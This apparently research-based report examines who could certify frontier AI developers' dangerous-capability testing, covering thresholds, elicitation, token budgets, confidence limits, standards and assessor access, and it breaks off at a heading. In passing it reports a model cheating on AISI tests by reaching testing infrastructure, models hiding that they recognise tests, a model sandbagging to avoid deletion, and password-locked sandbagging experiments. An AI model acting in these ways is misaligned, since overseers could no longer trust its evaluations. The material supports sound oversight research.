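# Who could certify the quality of frontier AI developers' own capability testing

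## What a capability test is and what it would mean to certify one

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. Before releasing a new model, it usually runs capability tests, which are experiments to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangers they test for and set capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. At launch, the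 developer describes the tests and their results in a model report, often called a system card.

So the developer writes the threshold, chooses the test, runs it, marks it and publishes the mark. Outsiders take part at some stages, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have a large say over when outside assessments happen, what they cover and what anyone publishes about them. The question is then who outside the company could vouch that the tests were well made, well run and truthfully reported. Whether the company kept to its own policy is a separate question. So is whether the model is safe, since a good test can find that a model is dangerous and a harmless model can pass a sloppy test.

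### One test from start to finish

Tarn, a fictional developer, is about to release a model called Tarn 4 and wants to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. The numbers in this example are close to those from real tests.

Tarn begins with a risk model, an account of who might attack whom and what stops them today. From this it writes a threshold, which a model reaches if it can break into the network of a mid-sized company and copy its customer database with no human help. Real thresholds are also written in prose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. Whether a model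 has reached this level depends heavily on how one interprets "many" and "hardened". Outsiders can read the threshold but normally not the risk model behind it, and there is some reason to withhold it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

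Tarn next needs tasks to test its model on. It cannot let the model attack a real company, so it builds a range, a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It also buys 50 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which used 50 challenges from the private security firm Irregular and allowed up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The report acknowledges that success on these challenges is only a proxy for real attack ability, since they run in isolation and include no hardened real-world targets. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

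Tasks can also leak into a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, already documented flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a replacement set from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Readers know this because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and an outsider with only the score could not have worked it out. Published tasks become training data, which gives developers a decent argument for keeping good tasks private.

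Then Tarn has to get the model's best performance, which is known as elicitation. Its engineers write prompts and build a scaffold (software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long job). They use a helpful-only version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They give the model ten attempts at the range, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

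The budget alone can decide the outcome. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", which Tarn's resembles, AISI found that no model it tested could finish with a budget under 30 million tokens. Had Tarn stopped each attempt at 10 million, it would probably have recorded zero successes out of ten, and its report would still have been true. A developer that wants a low score can therefore get one without falsifying anything. Scores can also be too high, for instance when engineers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, so AISI keeps the two sets separate. Outsiders probably know less about this step than about any other. *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a cybersecurity model, criticizes the big developers' system cards for giving cyber scores taken from many attempts, or with extended reasoning switched on, without the budget, scaffold and sampling details needed to reconstruct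 them.

Tarn 4 gets through the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completes 22 of the 32 steps on average. (These are the figures that AISI reported in April 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.) Tarn could now say that the model succeeds 30% of the time, or that it completes 69% of the steps, or simply that it can do the attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

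1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

which for *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10 comes to about 97%. Which number is right depends on the risk model. An attacker who can try again at leisure faces odds nearer 97%, and one whom the victim's security staff would catch after the first failure faces 30%.

Developers also choose how to score a test. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts ended with the model running its own code on the target. It had changed the metric slightly since its previous system card to match the public leaderboard, which raised scores a little. On another benchmark, it replaced the public grading program because it concluded that the program could not reliably trace an attack to the right flaw. Both changes look sensible, but an outsider would need logs of the model's actions to check them, and developers do not normally publish those.

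Someone must now decide whether success in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated network, with no security staff watching it, means that Tarn 4 can break into a mid-sized company and so crosses the threshold. AISI's long-term aim is to set in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. Where a developer has not done that, the decision is a judgement. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.

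Astra is a useful case because the evidence was mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September it said the model had reached it. It based this partly on a trial in which its own experts set the model to attack a hardened browser. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to break the official release. Irregular ran its own tests and, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings need not conflict, since the targets differed. But the threshold concerns hardened targets, so Irregular's evidence alone would not have settled whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI took the more cautious view, but a company that preferred the other view could have found evidence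 to support it.

Finally, Tarn writes two paragraphs and a chart for its model report. Brundage and colleagues list the underlying evidence a developer could open to an auditor: documentation of the method, test data, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of the model's outputs. They argue that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Published results can also contain honest mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its figures on a set of health questions because someone had misconfigured the test, and readers learned of the error from the company.

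### Result, method or organisation

A certificate for Tarn's test could cover different things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such assessments, allows a claim, a set of data, a process or a whole organisation to be assessed, among other things. For capability tests, it makes sense to consider the result, the method and the organisation separately.

Certifying the result means confirming that a competent outsider would get the same answer. This is hard because such tests involve few attempts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%, so an outsider who repeated the test and saw 6 successes would not have shown that Tarn was wrong. The model may also change between tests. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.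 That rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely. A certified result therefore applies only to the version tested and the method used.

Certifying the method means finding that the test was sound. A result can be reproducible and still be worthless. For example, everyone who runs the test with the 10-million-token budget will get zero. The certifier has to check whether the tasks match the risk model, whether the elicitation was serious, whether the model had been exposed to the answers, and whether the scoring was fair. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' policies, argues for this kind of check. It gave one developer only 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the developer promised to seek such input "as deemed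 appropriate". The raters wanted outsiders to validate the protocols, but the developer had mainly asked them for information.

A certificate for the organisation would cover whether Tarn reliably tests well and acts on what it finds. One good test of Tarn 4 is weak evidence about Tarn 5, or about the updated Tarn 4 that ships in the spring. An assessor would want to know whether the testers have enough time and computing power, whether anyone can overrule them, and what happened the last time they reported bad news. Other industries have a model for this in management-system certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as an outside check of a company's policies and procedures, with continuing audits of whether the company follows them. The weakness of this model is that a company can have excellent procedures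 and still run a bad test.

None of these would certify that the model is safe. In 2024 AISI judged the science too young for independent tests to do that. Certifying the quality of the testing is a more limited task and may be possible sooner, at least for the parts where people can agree on what good testing looks like.

### Certificates and second opinions

People use the terms for outside checking loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish four of them. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that Tarn made ten attempts and not forty. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, and a capability test is one kind. An assessment may involve verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic assessment of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and Brundage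 and colleagues hold that an audit of a frontier developer must draw on non-public information.

Carnahan and Phelps explain that testing produces information but "does not include an attestation". An attestation is a formal statement, made after a review and a decision, that something meets specified requirements. It is called a declaration when the supplier makes it about its own product, and a certification when an independent body makes it. Accreditation is a formal finding that the assessor is competent and independent enough to do the work.

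Irregular gave a second opinion on Astra by running its own challenges and reporting what the model could do. This is valuable, and where the challenges overlap with OpenAI's tests, it is evidence about whether OpenAI's results are reliable. But Irregular did not measure OpenAI's testing against a written standard or state that the testing met one. If a second opinion disagrees with the developer's results, readers know there is a problem but not whose test is at fault, and even if the results agree, both tests may share the same flaw.

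A certificate for Tarn would have to read more like "The cyberattack test of this exact version of Tarn 4 met this standard for task design, elicitation, scoring and reporting, and this finding lapses if the model changes materially." That requires a written standard, someone who has seen the evidence, and a named body that takes responsibility for the statement and can withdraw it. Carnahan and Phelps call the repeated checks that keep such a statement valid "surveillance". For models that change from month to month, these checks could easily become most of the work.

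### The candidates and the questions to put to them

Several kinds of body might certify developers' capability testing. Government testing institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models before and after release. Private assessors, such as Irregular or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, test models by arrangement with the developer. Accredited auditors would check the testing against a standard, and a law could require developers to hire them. Independent researchers in universities and elsewhere study models on their own initiative. Regulators with disclosure powers could require developers to hand over evidence about their tests, and could penalise false statements.

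The same four questions apply to each of them.

Whether an assessment is independent depends on who picks the assessor, sets the scope and decides what the public may read. Hiring an outside assessor does not guarantee independence. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an external body that acts for the provider and under its control still counts as the provider's own. The same definitions put regulators who protect consumers in a middle category, as representatives of the users, so even they are not strictly third parties.

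A certifier needs enough access to judge the test. For Tarn's test, that means at least the tasks, prompts, budgets and logs, and perhaps the helpful-only version of the model.

A body can be free of the developer's control and still gain from a particular verdict, because it hopes for the next contract or has staked its reputation on a prediction.

A certifier would need to be able to do the work in time. AISI sorts its testing into tiers. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The deepest uses expert testers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, and the testing alone can take several weeks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model on 3 September. An assessor who started at the announcement would not have finished even the lightest tier by then. Irregular's results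 were in the system card on 3 September, so it must have had access earlier.

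## What standard the tests could be held to, and how they measure up

A certificate for Tarn's test would need a written standard, and several existing documents could supply parts of it. Some set demanding requirements for the test itself and others mostly cover the paperwork around it, but all leave the hardest decisions to judgement.

### What the existing documents ask for

The most demanding standard is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that companies building the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its rules on testing are in Appendix 3, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online *Safety & Security Chapter*.

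Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines a test as internally valid if its result is as accurate as science allows within the test setting, and externally valid if the result is a fair proxy for what the model would do elsewhere. A test is reproducible if others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match both what the relevant misusers could manage and the tools the model will have in normal use. As a guide, testers should have a relevant PhD, three years in the field or something comparable. They should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for re-runs, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless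 the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable.

A certifier could check some of these requirements against a calendar and a staff list, but much of the rest depends on words like "adequate", "appropriate" and "large enough". The Code gives examples of how to show internal validity, such as measuring statistical power and inspecting logs in detail, but a developer may show it in other ways. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond best practice, so the standard changes over time without anyone recording what it currently requires. The Code can be more specific. It defines an outside hacking threat as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. But it sets no such figures for the misusers whom a developer's elicitation must match, and refers instead to the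 developer's own risk scenario. A developer whose scenario assumes an attacker with little money and time could test on a small budget and argue that it complies.

US guidance is more general. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), organisations should specify why they are developing a system, what it requires, who has a stake in it and which settings matter. A certifier could use that to ask whether Tarn had a proper risk model, but not to decide whether ten attempts were enough. More specific guidance may come from the government institutes. In July 2026, AISI and NIST's testing arm, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities. The same month, according to AISI, an international network of measurement bodies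 met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice.

The most specific document, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up this checklist for model reports after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas like cybersecurity. Under the checklist, a report should give the number of test questions, a sample question and response, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. It should also say what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, whether the developer registered this in advance, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed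 about them.

STREAM has a sensible way to handle details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement, which is already close to a small certificate. But McCaslin and colleagues are clear that the checklist addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Even to assess the reporting, somebody has to decide whether a developer has described its elicitation in "sufficient detail".

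### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation is the obvious worry, because a low score lets a developer release a model without extra safeguards. AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks the model would solve with more engineering effort. Even small changes to the test setup matter. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit more than one answer to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, the extra submissions added 9 points to the score when the models got no feedback and 25 points when they learned whether each answer was correct.

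The right test depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, so a cyber test should probably give the model the same feedback. That reasoning is weaker for a pathogen test, because someone following a faulty recipe may not find out for weeks.

Tests can also be broken. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure. The case drew attention because the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get at AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to search its logs for cheating and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. It has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and undetected cheating can raise scores.

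Test questions that a model saw in training also push scores up, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. The EU Code suggests keeping test data separate from training data and respecting canary strings, unique pieces of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. An outsider can see that a test has a canary string, but would have to search the training data to know whether the developer filtered the test out.

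The tests can also be judged on whether their tasks represent the danger. A model that answers written questions about viruses well may not be much help in a laboratory. Comparisons with human performance are supposed to help, but McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports describe a model as above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. A model that outperforms first-year students at virology is much less alarming than one that outperforms virologists. The EU Code asks developers to document how the test setting differs from the real one, which gives a certifier a basis for challenging the tests but doesn't settle how much difference is too much.

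Finally, a developer can run good tests and report them selectively. It can publish only the results from a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around them. It can also alter a public benchmark without fully explaining the changes. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a biology benchmark that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can no longer compare the score with published ones unless they know exactly what changed.

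### How much the computing budget changes the answer

The best evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, and from the technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI. The researchers let each model keep working and recorded how its score rose as it used more tokens, rather than scoring it once at a fixed budget. The cyber part had 71 short capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and a simulated network, "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. Ten models tried the short tasks and five tried the network, with five attempts per task. The models received feedback on whether they had succeeded but no hints about partial progress.

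Models solved about 8% of the short cyber tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget also affects the apparent rate of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

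The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off long tasks, such as breaking into a company, before shorter ones.

Not every test needs an enormous budget. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared their scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow with those at much larger budgets.

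| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
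| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure is rough, since it rests on 12 problems and has a spread of 11 points either way. The two software figures seem inconsistent with the briefing, in which going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. They differ because the table counts from the top of the usual range, and some evaluators already allow 7 or 16 million tokens on these benchmarks. A rule such as "use ten times the usual budget" would therefore waste a lot of money on some tests and might still allow too few tokens on others.

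A better rule would ask whether the score had stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where *y*(*B*) is the score at the full budget *B*, and *g* is the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the current trend continued. They call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1. If Tarn's model solved 60% of its tasks with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, *g* would be about 6.6, and the 62% would be a lower bound on what the model can do.

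On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving by this measure at 50 million tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve new tasks, but testing the strongest models with that many tokens may be impractical on cyber tasks. A flat curve isn't conclusive either. HealthBench scores barely moved with more tokens, but they rose by 14 points on average when models could submit more than one answer and the best one counted. In many cases the model found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

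### Models that recognise a test

Models now often work out that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it sabotages work or deceives its users.

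A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the models' internal activity and found signs that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's model report offers little estimate of how the choices changed. The changes might have made the model look better or worse, by a little or a lot. The complaint seems fair, because a reader who doesn't know the direction of an error can't correct for it.

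Outsiders who see only a model's output may not notice when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals.

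These figures matter less for capability tests, because a model that recognises a cyber test and still tries its hardest gets a valid score. The danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The EU Code requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging but doesn't specify a test for it. A standard could require evidence that a model's score stays about the same whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. Requiring that the model never suspect a test would be impractical, because few of the newest models would pass.

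### What a certifier would recompute

Suppose that Tarn also ran its model 50 times against a hardened network and reports no successes. What would a certifier do with this?

She would start with the arithmetic. If a model's true success rate is 2%, then 10 attempts will show at least one success only about 18% of the time, while 100 attempts will show one about 87% of the time. A developer that stops at 10 will probably conclude that the model can't do it, and an attacker who tries 100 times will probably get in. For Tarn's 50 failures, the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

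(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 5.8%. At that rate an attacker would have an even chance of success after 12 attempts. To bring the limit down to 1%, Tarn would need 299 attempts without a success.

Next she would read the logs. If 5 of the 50 attempts crashed because of a fault in the simulated network, they should not count, and the limit rises to 6.4% with the remaining 45. In another 20, the model might have run out of tokens while still working. If Tarn claims only that the model fails at this token budget, those 20 are genuine failures and the limit stays at 6.4%. If Tarn claims that the model lacks the ability, they provide very little evidence, and the other 25 attempts allow a true rate of up to about 11%.

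She would also want to know whether Tarn made only 50 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. If Tarn ran three batches of 50, there is a 74% chance that at least one had no successes, and Tarn could publish only that batch. The published batch would not reveal the others. The certifier would need a complete record of every attempt Tarn started, preferably one that the testers could not edit.

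All these calculations account only for bad luck and assume that each attempt is independent. If Tarn used one poor prompt against one network, 5,000 attempts would not show what a better prompt could do or how the model would perform on other networks. To find out, the certifier has to try other prompts herself or find someone who can.

### What a score for a document can show

Several groups have graded what developers publish. The largest exercise is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Other team members then reviewed every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at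 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%.

The criteria on outside involvement were demanding. One developer's promise to seek input on its test protocols earned 25%. But a framework that is weak on internal testing can still earn full marks on some criteria if it commits to robust testing by third parties. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

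SaferAI acknowledges that its scores grade commitments, and that a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. The company could also break the promise. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model report. Scores also depend heavily on which documents are assessed. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looked at what the companies do outside their frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings, but a certifier in the same position would have to recuse itself.

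Model reports give more direct evidence about the tests than frameworks do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM checklist. All three came out before the checklist existed, so they show what developers chose to disclose without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported with the requirements of the EU Code. It looks for details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests, or results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

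If a report omits the token budget, readers can't check whether the budget was adequate. The developer may still have tested well, and some outsiders may know the figure, since several developers share details privately with government institutes. A complete report can also describe a poor test. Tarn could truthfully fill in every line of the STREAM checklist for a test with too small a budget, but a knowledgeable reader would then see the budget and know not to trust a low score.

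### Whether it is too early for a pass mark

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a proper standard yet. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly. Most existing AI standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems built for narrow purposes. Some safety practices that developers have since adopted fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

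The budget results support this argument. Suppose a standards body had used AISI's earlier cyber work to set a standard of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tests that met it would now put the best models' time horizon at about 2 hours, while tests with a larger budget put it at 14 hours. Developers would have had a certificate for tests that missed most of what their models could do, and a good excuse not to spend more. A pass mark for the model would be even harder to set, because somebody would have to decide what success rate on a simulated network is too high, and neither the EU Code nor STREAM gives a number.

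The usual reply is to certify reporting and procedure first. A certifier doesn't need a theory of dangerous capabilities to count attempts, recompute a confidence limit, confirm which version of the model Tarn tested or check that the published results include every run. A procedural rule can also remain useful after progress has made a fixed number obsolete. For example, "Raise the budget until the score stops rising, or state that it was still rising" would have made sense in 2025 and still does. McCaslin and colleagues compare their checklist to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, which cover what a trial report must contain, not the merits of the drug.

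This reply seems right within its limits, and the work could start now. The objection is that people will misread the certificate. A company that has one will be tempted to announce that outsiders have certified its safety testing, and few customers or politicians will ask whether the certificate covers the choice of tasks and the quality of the elicitation. A test is most likely to miss a dangerous ability because of weaknesses in those two areas, and for now judging them requires an expert who is willing to say whether the work was good enough and explain why. A certificate that covers only reporting and procedure should therefore state prominently that nobody has vouched for the choice of tasks or the elicitation.

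## How much of the model an assessor needs to see

A certifier who checks Tarn's 50 failed attempts needs access to both the company's records and the model itself. A developer can grant one without the other, and can give full or partial access to the model.

### From the public product to the weights

An assessor with no special access can test only the product that Tarn sells, and only once it is on sale. If Tarn reported that its model could not write a working attack and the public version writes one, she has caught a false result. But she learns very little if the public version fails, because its safeguards may block an ability that the model has, and Tarn's limits on customers may keep her from running enough attempts.

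A private interface before release solves the timing problem. The assessor can repeat Tarn's test, see whether she gets a similar score, and look for weak elicitation by trying better prompts and tools. This is black-box access, meaning she sends inputs and reads outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much, because the outputs are concrete evidence of how the system behaves, whatever goes on inside it.

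A low score could still mean that the model refused to answer. Testing the helpful-only version avoids most refusals, and it helps if the assessor can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. She can then catch a developer that measured its safeguards and reported the result as a lack of ability.

The next level of access is to the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This can reveal that a model misread the task, gave up early or suspected it was being tested. But this evidence is incomplete. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked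 full access to their reasoning.

With fine-tuning, the assessor trains the model a little more on her own examples. This can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, including ones the model is hiding. The best evidence comes from a contest between researchers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five language models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and flagging all three models that were not underperforming.

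In the second round the blue team could also fine-tune, and it classified two of the five correctly, a small improvement. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperformers to full performance. The blue team still did badly because a demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. That ambiguity is acceptable to a certifier of capability tests, who wants to know what the model can do and doesn't have to prove that it was holding back.

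The result may overstate how well fine-tuning works. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Their tests also had clear right answers. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, so an assessor needs a correct example of the task on which the model is underperforming. Such an example is easy to supply for a multiple-choice question but much harder for a 20-hour attack on a company network.

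An assessor may also be able to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. She can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns linked to, say, deception. The blue team's probes correctly flagged one underperformer. But the red team had taught some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. These habits set off false alarms, and the blue team struggled to tell which readings to trust.

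Holding the full weights adds little for an assessor who can already run any program on the model remotely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the techniques that each kind of access allows. With this remote access, she can do everything that the weights would allow, except copy them. A copy would give her independence, since a remote assessor has to trust that the developer has connected her to the right model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, a statistical signature that would let an auditor check whether the model she tested is the one the company deployed.

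### Model, information and time

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) attempts a definition. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combines them into three access levels matched to the standards in the Code.

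| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and classifiers that can be switched off | Brief statements about the results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, which adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, and log-probabilities | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
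| AL3 | White-box, which adds full access to internal activity and freer forms of fine-tuning | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative than the state of the art |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a model is a step change or the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

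Access to log-probabilities, which give the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, can save an assessor time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An assessor who can only sample answers would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points after 100 tries. With log-probabilities, she can read the 30% from a single query, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Log-probabilities help much less with a 32-step attack, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

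Assessors need enough time as well as enough access. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a few weeks or less, assessors can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that broke. A longer period causes delay, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the assessor has tested the wrong version.

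The information side covers training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. Information about the tests is the most important for certifying them. At the minimal level, a developer makes brief statements about its results. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, once received an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. That is better than nothing, but it doesn't let METR judge whether the internal tests were any good. A certifier would want the full reports and transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3, alongside white-box access. That grouping is awkward because a certifier counting Tarn's attempts needs transcripts long before she needs the model's internals. But Charnock and colleagues also say that companies need not offer the same level on every dimension, which would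 allow AL1 access to the model with AL3 information about the tests.

The definitions of the access levels are not settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a taskforce run by the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues. But it puts raw reasoning at AL2, while they put it at AL1. An assessor who reports "AL1 access" would therefore still have to say whether she saw the reasoning.

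### The case for white-box access

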